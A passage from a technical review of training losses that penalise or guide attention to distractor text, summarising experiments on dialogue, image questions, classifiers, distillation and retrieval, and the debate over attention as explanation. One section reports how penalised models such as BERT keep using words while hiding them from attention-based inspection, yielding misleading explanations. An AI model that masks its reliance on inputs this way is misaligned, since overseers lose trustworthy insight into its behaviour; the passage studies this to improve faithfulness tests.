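| Rare words, beginning | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Rare words, middle | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Rare words, end | 1.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Recurrent networks tend to attend more to recent text, so distractors at the end receive more attention regardless of their content. Xing and Gulla therefore rely mainly on the results for the middle position, where training with the penalty did best with both pairs. At the end, training on distractors without the penalty did slightly better. At the beginning, both kinds of training raised the ratio, though it stayed low.

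Comparing distractors with a genuine message in nearly the same place removes much of the effect of position. When the distractors were common words at the end, the model trained without distractors gave them a score of 77.2 and the genuine message just before them 69.5. Training with distractors reversed the order, with 60.2 for the distractors and 65.8 for the genuine message. Adding the penalty lowered these scores to 51.7 and 56.4, but the distractors' score was still about 92% of the genuine message's, so by this comparison the penalty added nothing to the effect of training with distractors.

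The ratios for all five designs, with random distractors in every test conversation, show how much the results varied.

| Design | No distractors in training | Penalty, inserted at 0.5 | Penalty, inserted at 0.7 | Penalty, always inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level attention | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Static | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| StaticUI | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Dynamic | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
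| Dynamic with utterance integration | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The typical improvement is about 0.1, and every design improved at some insertion probability. The 0.93 for the last design at a probability of 0.7 is probably a copying error, because the detailed scores behind it are identical to those of the token-level model trained without distractors on all three random test sets. The four designs other than StaticUI have no control trained with distractors but without the penalty, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the penalty.

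Always inserting distractors made StaticUI with the penalty much worse, giving it a ratio of 0.94 and the highest perplexity of the 23 models. The lack of clean conversations in training can't be the whole explanation, because StaticUI with the same insertions and no penalty had a ratio of 0.69 and a perplexity of 44.1. The static and dynamic models without utterance integration also did well with the penalty and constant insertion. The failed model's ratios on the fixed sentences ranged from 0.21 to 1.53, so it may have been an unlucky training run. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.65 is also uncertain.

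In the best setting, perplexity was 44.6 without distractors in training and 44.9 with the penalty, so the penalty did little harm to the prediction of replies but brought no visible benefit. Xing and Gulla list perplexities only for clean conversations and report that those on the test sets with distractors were similar. If distractors hardly changed how well the models predicted the real replies, the penalty had little room to improve those predictions. Xing and Gulla did not test whether the models wrote better replies when distractors were present, so their experiment shows that attention changed but does not show that the models became less distractible.

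### Questions about images

Deng and colleagues measured how their loss, sPMC, affects a model's answers. The loss rewards attention to the part of an image that a phrase describes. They tested it on seven sets of questions, two of which check whether a model reports things that the image doesn't show. They compared the results with those of the original models and of the same models after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which separates the effect of the loss from the effect of further training. The table gives the average score on four of the sets.

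| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 71.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.8 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning with a loss on the full attention pattern | 53.7 | 61.9 |
| Fine-tuning with sPMC | 65.0 | 73.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both models worse. With sPMC, the smaller model scored 6.2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning and the larger one 3.6 points higher, but each scored only about 2 points higher than the original model. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision shows the same pattern on these four tests, averaging 50.2 originally, 46.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 51.4 with sPMC.

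The first comparison isolates the effect of the loss, because the data and the training method are the same. The second matters to anyone deciding whether to train at all. Much of the benefit in this experiment came from undoing damage caused by the fine-tuning data, which came largely from image captions. Better examples might have done less damage and left the attention loss less to repair.

Across three models and seven tests, sPMC beat ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons and the original model in 19. The largest gain was from 44.1 to 49.1, which the paper reports as 11.3%, for the smallest model on HallusionBench, one of the two tests for invented content. Many other gains were under one point, and the results table has a single score for each model with no margin of error, so the consistency across tests is better evidence than any single difference.

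The choice of heads had a larger effect than these gains. In the 2-billion-parameter model, using random late heads, or selected heads from all layers, lowered scores by about 4 to 5 points. Since sPMC beat the original model by only about 2 points, these alternatives probably left the model worse than the original. A similar loss could therefore make a model worse if the heads are badly chosen. Deng and colleagues did not test rewarding attention to randomly chosen regions through the selected heads, which would have shown how much the gain depended on the regions being right.

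Training changed the attention as intended. On 200 sample images, the selected heads put more of their image attention on the marked regions, while their total attention to the image fell only slightly. In one of the paper's examples, however, the question was about a blurred pet bed in the background, and the trained model missed it. A model trained to concentrate its attention may overlook faint evidence, and a distractor penalty could similarly make a model miss a brief remark that matters.

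Deng and colleagues found gains in accuracy on ordinary images. They didn't insert distractors into the test images or compare performance on the same image with and without irrelevant content, so the experiment doesn't directly measure distractibility.

### Image classifiers and a video game

Hundal and colleagues tested CAMAL, the loss they apply to a classifier's heatmaps, by training six models on each of three datasets: breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cat and dog, and 102 kinds of flower. They repeated each run ten times on different splits of the data, so the results are more reliable than those from the dialogue and question-answering experiments.

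Hundal and colleagues compared CAMAL with training on the task loss alone and with a second baseline that, like CAMAL, supervised attention. This baseline took its target regions from CLIP, a general model of images and text, and the regions were often fragmentary or on the wrong part of the image. CAMAL took its regions from segmentation masks, which outline the object. The researchers measured how well a heatmap matched the object by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover together.

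Averaging their results over the 18 combinations of model and dataset gives the following picture.

| Training | Overlap of heatmap and object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 7.0% | 85.6% |
| Attention loss with CLIP regions | 5.4% | 87.5% |
| Attention loss with segmentation masks (CAMAL) | 61.3% | 88.8% |

CAMAL raised the average overlap almost ninefold and the average accuracy by about 3 points. It beat training with the task loss alone in 16 of 18 cases. The largest gains were about 12 points, for two models on the ultrasound scans, but half of all the gains were smaller than 2.3 points. On the pet images, the accuracy of one transformer, ViT, fell from 86.6% to 84.0%.

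In the table, the CLIP baseline's heatmaps overlapped the objects even less than those of models trained without any attention loss, yet its accuracy was 1.9 points higher than theirs. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from separate experiments. In the direct comparison between the two attention losses, CAMAL had the higher accuracy in only nine of 18 cases, and its average advantage of about 1 point came entirely from two of the six models, ResNet and ConvNeXt. Much of the accuracy gain therefore seems not to depend on attention to the right region. An additional loss of this kind may help in other ways, for example by making training more stable. The standard deviation of ViT's accuracy across runs on the ultrasound scans was 10.7 points with the task loss alone and 2.8 points with CAMAL.

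Hundal and colleagues similarly conclude that attention supervision mainly improves the attention itself, and that its benefits for the task are smaller and depend on the setting.

They also tested whether the highlighted regions mattered to the prediction. They blacked out pixels in order of their importance on the heatmap and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell, then started from a black image and restored the pixels in the same order. Confidence fell and recovered faster with CAMAL than with the task loss alone. The area under the confidence curve was 13.6% lower for removal and 6.4% higher for restoration. So the heatmaps became a better guide to the parts of the image that the models used, though this test doesn't show that the models ignored the rest.

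A further experiment added the loss to reinforcement learning in four scenarios based on the video game *Doom*, with five runs each. The heatmaps matched the relevant objects significantly better than without the loss. The average game score was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Hundal and colleagues did not train classifiers with only the penalty on background attention, so their results can't show whether the penalty alone would have raised accuracy less. The test images also had ordinary backgrounds, and a classifier that relies on the background can still do well on these if the same kinds of background appear in training.

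### Removing misleading words during distillation

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with text and evaluated the models' answers in *Learning to Focus*. Their method, LeaF, is a form of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The paper calls it causal attention distillation, but its loss compares only the two models' outputs. It does not penalise attention weights or train the student to match the teacher's.

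LeaF identifies misleading tokens in problems that the teacher model solves and the student model doesn't. It measures how sensitive each model's loss is to small changes in each token, then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 within the problem. Tokens that affect the student far more than the teacher are candidates, such as one with a value of 0.9 for the student and 0.1 for the teacher. LeaF counts a candidate as misleading only if both models answer correctly after it is removed.

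The method then makes copies of the problem with one misleading stretch of text removed from each. Removing all of them at once worked less well, because it tended to break up the sentences. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on both versions:

L = λ · L_original + (1 − λ) · L_shortened

Here λ sets the relative weight of two losses on outputs, not the weight of a penalty on attention. A more extensive version of LeaF also removes misleading text from the earlier part of a worked solution before the student model learns to continue it.

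Guo and colleagues trained three student models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and tested each on three maths and three programming benchmarks. The table shows average scores.

| Student and subject | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | LeaF, problem text only | LeaF, problem and solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 25.0 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, code | 15.4 | 17.4 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
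| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 44.3 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 27.7 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 42.9 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, code | 14.4 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 21.9 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary distillation, except in Llama-3.2-1B's programming scores. The fuller version of LeaF added between 1.7 and 2.9 points in every row. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 2.41 points for maths, which matches the result of taking the better of the two versions on each benchmark. The fuller version alone gained an average of 2.25 points.

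In a control experiment, removing the same number of tokens at random lowered accuracy on two of the three maths benchmarks compared with ordinary distillation and raised it slightly on the third. The gain from LeaF therefore depends on which tokens it removes and doesn't come merely from training on shortened problems. Removing the tokens hardest to predict helped a little on the two easier benchmarks but did no better than random removal on the hardest one, which suggests that the comparison with a teacher matters for difficult problems.

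The paper also reports that removing misleading words from the training problems, with no further training, raised the small models' accuracy by over 20% in maths and over 10% in programming. Some of that gain may come from how the words were selected, since a token counts as misleading in LeaF only if the models answer correctly without it. The results after training don't have this problem, because nobody removed words from the test questions.

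LeaF's misleading words were part of the original problems, and some may have been relevant to the answer even though they misled the student. The benchmarks contained no inserted distractors, so the scores don't measure how much an irrelevant sentence would harm the trained models. The conference abstract of *Learning to Focus* also lists multi-hop question answering, where a model must combine several facts, among the improved tasks. The paper's evidence that attention to misleading words fell includes a worked example with attention maps. But training also changed everything else that affects the output, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to that fall.

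### Attention losses on retrieved passages

The most obvious practical use for a distractor penalty is to help a model answer from documents supplied by a search tool when some of them are useless. There is little direct evidence that a penalty helps large language models do this. Recent work instead applies related losses to other parts of the system or rewards attention to chosen text.

Several of these losses act before the answering model reads anything. *AttnComp* trains its document filter on labels from repeated rounds of selection, and a document is labeled relevant only if it is kept in every round. If the filter works, the answering model receives fewer distractors, but it is no better at ignoring the ones that remain.

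Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Topical Similarity*, add an attention loss to a retriever, the model that finds the passages. Their method, CERA, trains the retriever to rank useful passages above misleading ones and trains the attention of a special summary token to match the words that human annotators marked as evidence. They report that this made attention a more faithful explanation of the retriever's behaviour while retrieval performance remained competitive. As with CAMAL, the clearest benefit is to the attention itself.

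*MSA* (2026) describes a design for very long inputs in which some layers of the language model choose a limited number of documents and attend only to those. An auxiliary loss trains this choice by pushing the internal representations of relevant and irrelevant passages apart. In at least one phase of training, this loss had ten times the weight of the ordinary language-modelling loss. A document that a layer doesn't choose gets no attention in that layer, whereas a penalty on softmax weights can only make the attention small. This is also riskier, because if a layer rejects a useful document, it can't attend to that document by adjusting its attention weights.

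The attention loss in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) acts on the answering model's own weights during fine-tuning, as a distractor penalty would, but for nearly the opposite purpose. It marks conflicting statements in the context and trains later tokens to attend to them, so that the answer stays faithful to the context. The loss averages 1 minus the attention weight over all pairs of a later token and a marked token. Since a token's attention weights sum to 1, giving all its attention to a marked statement of 20 tokens would lower its average only from 1 to 0.95. The loss therefore falls less per unit of attention when the marked statement is long. Success with this method would show that training can make a model use text it might otherwise neglect, which is a different skill from ignoring useless passages.

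A convincing test on retrieved passages would fine-tune the same language model on the same questions and distractors, with and without the penalty, and compare its answers on clean and distracting inputs. Xing and Gulla included the right control, a model trained on distractors without the penalty, but they used it to compare attention, not answers. The penalty may also add little to training on distractors alone. In the small Llama model that Yang and colleagues trained on maths problems, such training left a gap of only 4 points for a penalty to close. The gap may be larger for retrieved passages, which are more varied than distractors made from templates.

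## Why low attention does not prove that text is ignored

Distractors may still affect the answers of a model trained with an attention penalty, even when it gives them almost no attention. Pruthi and colleagues showed that a model can use words while barely attending to them. They trained several text classifiers with the log penalty, but applied it to words that the task required. A model that kept its accuracy while giving those words almost no attention must still have been using them.

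### Penalising words that the task needs

In the film-review test, the model had to decide whether a short review was positive or negative. Each review was followed by the opening sentence of a random Wikipedia page, which had no bearing on the answer. Training penalised attention to every word of the review but not to the Wikipedia sentence. This reverses a distractor penalty, because it pushed attention off the relevant text and onto the distractor.

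They compared BERT with two simpler models. The embedding model passes an attention-weighted sum of word vectors to a linear classifier, so each vector contains no information about the other words before attention combines them. The LSTM model reads the text in both directions, then passes an attention-weighted sum of the resulting vectors to a linear classifier. For BERT, the table shows the attention mass of the head that attends most to the review.

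| Model | λ | Attention mass on the review | Accuracy | Accuracy without the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 96.2% | 90.8% | 50.4% |
| BERT | 0.1 | under 0.01% | 90.7% | |
| BERT | 1 | under 0.001% | 90.2% | |
| LSTM | 0 | 77.7% | 76.9% | 49.1% |
| LSTM | 0.1 | 0.04% | 60.6% | |
| LSTM | 1 | 0.07% | 61.0% | |
| Embedding | 0 | 48.4% | 70.7% | 48.9% |
| Embedding | 0.1 | 36.4% | 67.9% | |
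| Embedding | 1 | 8.7% | 48.4% | |

With the penalty, BERT lost almost no accuracy, although it could only guess without the review. The embedding model's accuracy fell to chance, even though it still gave the review 8.7% of its attention. Anyone who judged the two models by their attention would wrongly conclude that the embedding model relied on the review more than BERT did.

In the other classification tasks, the penalty covered far fewer words, and even the simple models kept their accuracy. One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, with labels derived from the pronouns. All three models stayed above 99% when attention to the pronouns was penalised, compared with 63 to 73% when the pronouns were missing. Another task was to tell surgeons from other physicians. BERT scored 97.2% with and without the penalty on attention to gendered words, and 95.0% when those words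 were missing. The difference of 2.2 points is small, so this task is weaker evidence than the film reviews.

For each model, Pruthi and colleagues considered only the training epochs with accuracy within 2% of the original, and kept the one with the least attention to the penalised words. This favours models that stay accurate with little attention to those words, but they were testing whether such models exist.

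Three graduate students also saw the LSTM's occupation predictions with the most attended words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention and none of those from the penalised model. They rated the penalised model's highlighting almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, against 3.00).

Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated the classification experiments with five random seeds, except for one task whose data were private. On the film reviews, a λ of 0.1 reduced BERT's largest attention mass from 67.4% to 0.04%, while its accuracy stayed at about 92%. In their own version of the BERT model, a λ of 1 lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points, but it was still more than 30 points higher than without the review.

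### How the information gets through

Pruthi and colleagues told Habacker and colleagues that the penalty covered only the last of BERT's 12 layers. This helps explain BERT's result, because the classification token could attend to the review without penalty in the first 11 layers and store information from it in its own vector. Attention to the review in the last layer was then unnecessary.

The BERT experiment therefore shows that attention in one layer is a poor guide to whether the model relies on a text. This result would apply directly to a distractor penalty that covers only late layers, but it doesn't show that a model can keep using text that it barely attends to in any layer. A penalty that covered as much as Hong and colleagues' complete block would leave fewer paths for the distractor to affect the output, though even a small attention weight can matter.

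The LSTM can use a word without attending to it, because its recurrent connections carry information from each word to its neighbours before the model computes attention. Attention on the word after "she", for example, can still pass on information about "she". To measure this, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in models trained with the penalty on the gender-identification task. The LSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. The embedding model, which has no such connections, fell to about 50%, which is chance on this task.

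Before the zeroing, the embedding model was right 99.2% of the time with only 0.8% of its attention on the pronouns, so that 0.8% must have carried nearly all the useful information. This is possible because a token's contribution to the output is its weight multiplied by its vector, and the penalty restricts only the weight. Suppose the pronoun has a weight of 0.008 and a vector of length 250, while the other words have a combined weight of 0.992 and share one vector of length 2. The contributions then have lengths of 2.0 and 1.98, so the pronoun counts about as much as all the other words together. Pruthi and colleagues found that the pronouns' vectors grew considerably during training in the embedding model but not in the LSTM, which could already pass the information along.

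Ordinary models also use vector length to control how much a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiplied each attention weight in BERT by the length of the vector it applies to. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, so it contributed little. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no lower on average. Attention weights can therefore overstate or understate a token's influence. A penalty on weight times length would prevent the embedding model's workaround, but it would not stop an LSTM from passing information between neighbouring tokens.

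The route that information takes around the penalty also depends on chance. Pruthi and colleagues trained recurrent models to copy, reverse or translate a sequence, and penalised attention to the input word that each output word depended on. Among models that differed only in their random seed, some attended one or two positions away from the relevant word, while others put all their attention on the first position. On a task that swaps neighbouring words, the penalised models were 99.8% accurate with 0.03% of their attention on the relevant words, compared with 96.4% for models with no attention. With a λ of 1, the penalty lowered the translation score from 24.4 to 20.6. Because the routes differ, blocking the one found in a trained model may not work for the next training run.

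It remains unclear why the embedding model failed on the film reviews but not on the pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that the model was too small, but when Habacker and colleagues made its vectors two and four times as long, its accuracy with a λ of 1 stayed at 51 to 52%. They suggest that the other tasks left useful words unpenalised, such as the name "Mark", while the film-review task penalised every word that could help. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained without pronouns could use the same names and did worse than the penalised models. A simpler possibility is that the vectors of a few pronouns are easier to enlarge than those of the thousands of words that can make a review positive or negative.

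### Useful words and real distractors

The task loss rewarded all these workarounds because the penalised words improved the predictions. Training therefore favoured any change that kept their content available at a low attention weight. A real distractor does not improve predictions. If random Wikipedia sentences follow film reviews, a sentence about a singer follows good reviews as often as bad ones, and treating singers as a good sign would hurt predictions as often as it helped. So training does not favour enlarging the singer's vector or finding another way to keep its content available despite the penalty.

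Training may also leave the singer's influence in place. If a distractor's content reaches the answer through an earlier layer and does no harm on the training examples, neither the task loss nor a penalty on later layers trains the model to remove it. The content could then do harm on a new input. The model would not have learned this route to get around the penalty, but attention weights in the penalised layers still wouldn't reveal it. Kukreja and colleagues found signs of such indirect routes even in models trained without a penalty.

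Training again rewards a model for keeping a distractor if the inserted text happens to predict the correct answer. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately created such a link in the occupation task by discarding nine in ten of the female surgeons and of the male physicians. More than 80% of the surgeons in their data were already men. Starting from 80 male and 20 female surgeons, this would leave 80 men and 2 women, so 98% of surgeons would be male. Pronouns therefore predicted the label well in these data, even though they have no bearing on what someone does for a living.

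Distractors inserted by an experimenter can also accidentally help a model predict the answer. For example, one class of examples may get them more often, or they may come from a source whose topics go with certain answers. Even distractors written to mislead can help, though less obviously. If every question has four options and the distractor always suggests a wrong one, a model can rule that option out and raise its chance of guessing right from 25% to 33%. An attention penalty would then fall on useful text, and training would reward the model for using that text while avoiding the penalty. If the training set is small and each example keeps the same distractor throughout training, the model can also use the distractor to recognise the example and recall its answer.

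A simple check is to train a model on the distractors alone and see whether it beats chance. The film-review experiment already includes this check, because deleting the review left only the Wikipedia sentence. BERT then scored 50.4%, about chance, which shows that it could extract nothing useful from that sentence.

### When the wrong guidance works as well

Better answers don't prove that a model has learned to ignore distractors either. The clearest example comes from questions about images. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two training methods, HINT and SCR, that make a model's answer more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. Both measure sensitivity with gradients and don't supervise attention weights, but their aim is similar to that of attention supervision.

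In the benchmark, VQA-CPv2, the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. A model that has learned to answer "white" to most questions about colour will do badly if white is rare in the test. HINT and SCR had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points, and researchers took this as a sign that the models had begun to use the relevant image regions. Shrestha and colleagues retrained the models with guidance towards irrelevant regions and towards random ones. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

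| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Guiding a model towards relevant regions rather than other regions made no significant difference. Models guided in these two ways were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions.

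Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the extra loss made the models fit the training data less closely, so they lost their bias towards the answers that were common there. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Losing that bias should lower accuracy on a second benchmark, VQAv2, where the same answers are common in the test set. Accuracy there did fall, from 64.4% to 61.3%, even when the guidance used the relevant regions. Shrestha and colleagues tested the idea further by replacing the guidance with a crude loss that pushed the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one. With this loss applied to just 1% of the training examples, accuracy on VQA-CPv2 was 48.9%.

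Guiding the models toward relevant regions did have some effect on which regions they used. Among correct answers, the most influential region was one of the three most relevant in 30% of cases with HINT and 20% with SCR, and both figures were lower with the other kinds of guidance. However, this improvement did not cause the gain in accuracy.

An attention penalty therefore needs a control that applies the same loss, with the same λ, to the wrong tokens. The experimenter could penalise attention to randomly chosen words, as many as the distractor contains. If the resulting model resists distractors as well as the one trained with correct labels, the correct labels did not produce the gain. The CLIP baseline of Hundal and colleagues came close to such a control because its regions were often misplaced. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training set, since a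 model that has learned to use the right evidence shouldn't get much worse there.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) disputes how informative the earlier tests of these methods are. It argues that many test questions can't be answered from the right evidence, because the visual features given to the model lack the relevant information. The training labels have the same fault. On one dataset, matching objects by position marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 had matching content. If about half the "relevant" labels are wrong, it is less surprising that random labels work as well. Labels for inserted distractors are much cleaner, so correct labels might make more of a difference there. The control is worth running because its result isn't obvious in advance.

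### The dispute over attention as explanation

Pruthi and colleagues contributed to a wider argument about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they mostly don't. In LSTM classifiers, the weights agreed only weakly with the effect of removing each word. For film reviews the rank correlation was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also replaced the attention weights in trained models with very different ones that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, attention could move from "waste" to "was" without changing the output. In simple models that average word vectors, attention agreed much more closely with gradient measures of importance.

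Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model computes its attention weights with parameters trained alongside the rest, so swapping in other weights afterwards reveals little about the model. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. They trained whole adversarial models to give similar predictions with different attention, which was possible but harder than Jain and Wallace had made it look. They also tested the weights by giving them, fixed, to a simple model that classified film reviews without using context. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the ordinary LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The ordinary weights had therefore captured some information about which words mattered.

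Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible to people or faithful to what the model does. Only faithfulness matters for a distractor penalty, and the penalty makes faithfulness harder to assume. To the extent that ordinary attention weights show which text is important, they do so because training adjusts them only to improve the model's answers. Once a loss acts on the weights directly, they can change for reasons unrelated to the answer. The objection about swapped weights also doesn't apply to the models of Pruthi and colleagues, which produced the misleading weights themselves.

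More recent work on language models suggests that attention is useful but needs calibration. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) deleted random parts of the input, recorded how the probability of the model's response changed, and learned a coefficient for each attention head that best predicted those changes. A plain average over heads was often quite inaccurate, but the weighted combination was about as reliable as methods that run many deletions for every new example. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that reason about images. Both methods take their evidence from deletions and use attention to predict the results with less computation. Coefficients learned before training with a penalty might well fail afterwards, because the penalty changes what a given attention weight means.

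Changing attention doesn't always change behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention that small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did no better at predicting text, and a larger Llama model may have done slightly worse. But they confirmed the increase only for words five tokens away and measured its effect on predictions at distances of 40 to 90, and they ran the Llama models with only two seeds. They also raised attention in every head at once, whereas Zhu and colleagues got a very large effect by boosting attention to the relevant document in 20 well-chosen heads.

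Studies that only observe attention do not settle whether a model ignores text that gets little of it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that ten language models gave a false claim in the prompt more attention on average when they answered wrongly, and the difference was significant in nine. The result held after allowing for the claim's length, but it is only a correlation, as is the similar result in *Lost in the Noise*.

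### Tests of reliance

A model relies on a piece of text if changing the text changes its answers, so the direct test is to change it. The simplest change is deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the influence of a passage on a response as

influence = log p(response | full input) − log p(response | input without the passage)

Suppose a model gives "48" a probability of 0.9 for Maria's soap problem, but only 0.5 when the problem includes the sentence about the neighbour. The sentence's influence on the correct answer is log 0.5 − log 0.9, or −0.59. Training that makes the model ignore the sentence should bring that influence close to zero, whatever happens to the attention weights. Over many questions, it is safer to average the absolute value of the influence, as Zhang and colleagues did with changes in accuracy.

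Deleting words at test time also measures reliance more directly than the comparison Pruthi and colleagues used for most of their tasks. They trained separate models without the penalised words and inferred reliance from the gap in accuracy. This shows how accurate a model can be without the words, but finding out whether a particular model uses them requires changing that model's input.

The influence of a distractor can also shrink because the model has become less sensitive to all of its input. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) guards against this by using three versions of each image, with all the objects, only the relevant ones, or only the irrelevant ones. A model passes the test for a question if its answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. For text, the third version would keep the question and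 the distractor but remove the facts needed to answer it. A model that still gives the same answer must be getting it from memory, the wording of the question, or the distractor.

The altered input should resemble inputs the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires this of any faithful measure of influence, since a model's output may change simply because the input is unfamiliar. Deleting a whole distractor sentence usually meets this requirement because it leaves an ordinary question, but deleting single words or forcing attention weights to zero may not. The zeroing test of Pruthi and colleagues is convincing for the LSTM, which kept working, but the embedding model's collapse could in principle be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

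To control for length, a second comparison should replace the distractor with another irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the answers change, the model is responding to the content of the sentences. Varying a single detail also helps. If the neighbour in the soap problem shopped every 7 months instead of every 10, and Codex's wrong answer changed from $960 to $672, the model would clearly be using the number of months, even if its attention to the sentence were close to zero.

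## Training for stable answers instead of low attention

Comparing a model's answers with and without a distractor tests whether the model relies on it, and the same comparison can be used as a training goal. Training then penalises the model only when the distractor changes its answer, and does not constrain attention. This targets distractibility directly instead of penalising attention, which is only a possible cause.

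### The consistency loss

A consistency loss grows with the difference between a model's outputs on two versions of the same input. To train their image model, Huynh and colleagues ran each multiple-choice question without distractor images and with 1, 2, 4 and 8 of them, and added a term to the task loss:

L = L_task + (λ / 4) · Σ_N KL(sg[p_0] ‖ p_N)

Here p_0 holds the model's probabilities for the answer options without distractors, and p_N holds those with N distractors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when they are equal:

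KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat p_0 as a fixed target, so the term pushes only on the answers given with distractors.

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.6 with one distractor. The divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

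With the distractor present, the consistency term's gradient on the logit of A is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so training raises that logit. This gradient shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 0.9. The task loss has a gradient of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 on the same logit, which shrinks to zero only as the probability approaches 1. Without the stop-gradient, the consistency term would also lower the logit of A on the clean input, with a gradient of 0.16, because that too would bring the two answers closer together.

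*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the stop-gradient on the altered input instead, to keep the model from giving every answer equal probability. Taken literally, its formula would pull the answer's probability on the clean input in the example from 0.9 towards 0.6, and only the task loss would counteract this.

With more than two options, the consistency term also penalizes changes that don't affect the task loss. If a distractor leaves the correct option at 0.7 but swaps the probabilities of two wrong ones, from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.2, the task loss stays at 0.36 while the divergence rises from 0 to 0.07.

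The clean answer can also be a bad target. If the model gives the correct answer, A, a probability of only 0.3 on the clean input and 0.4 with the distractor, the consistency term pushes the 0.4 down towards 0.3. In Huynh and colleagues' setup, the task loss pushes the other way, and six times as hard when the two terms have equal weight. Other forms of consistency training lack this safeguard because they don't use correct answers. One form samples the model's own response to a clean prompt and trains the model to repeat it on the altered prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can make a model's existing misalignment worse, which is also the warning in the title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026).

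Longer answers are harder to compare than multiple-choice ones because they have a set of probabilities for every token instead of a single set, and each set depends on the tokens before it. The usual solution is to average the divergence over tokens. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) calls this average a surrogate and leaves open whether lowering it makes the final answers agree more often.

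### How distractor images cause errors

Before training, Huynh and colleagues measured how much distractor images hurt the performance of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision. They took 9,052 questions from five benchmarks and added as many as five distractor images to each, mostly of the same kind as the relevant image. For four of the benchmarks, they rejected any distractor that could support an answer by itself.

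They asked each question several times, rotating the options so that the correct one occupied every position. Average accuracy is the share of all runs the model gets right, while circular accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets every run of it right. A model that is right in three runs out of four on every question would have an average accuracy of 75% and a circular accuracy of 0%.

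Across the three models, average accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with one distractor and 13.3 points with five. To separate the effects of content and length, the researchers replaced every distractor with a black image of the same size. Five black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, so about three quarters of the loss came from the distractors' content. The share varied between benchmarks. On MIMIC, which tests counting, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by 5.2 points with real distractors and 4.0 with black images.

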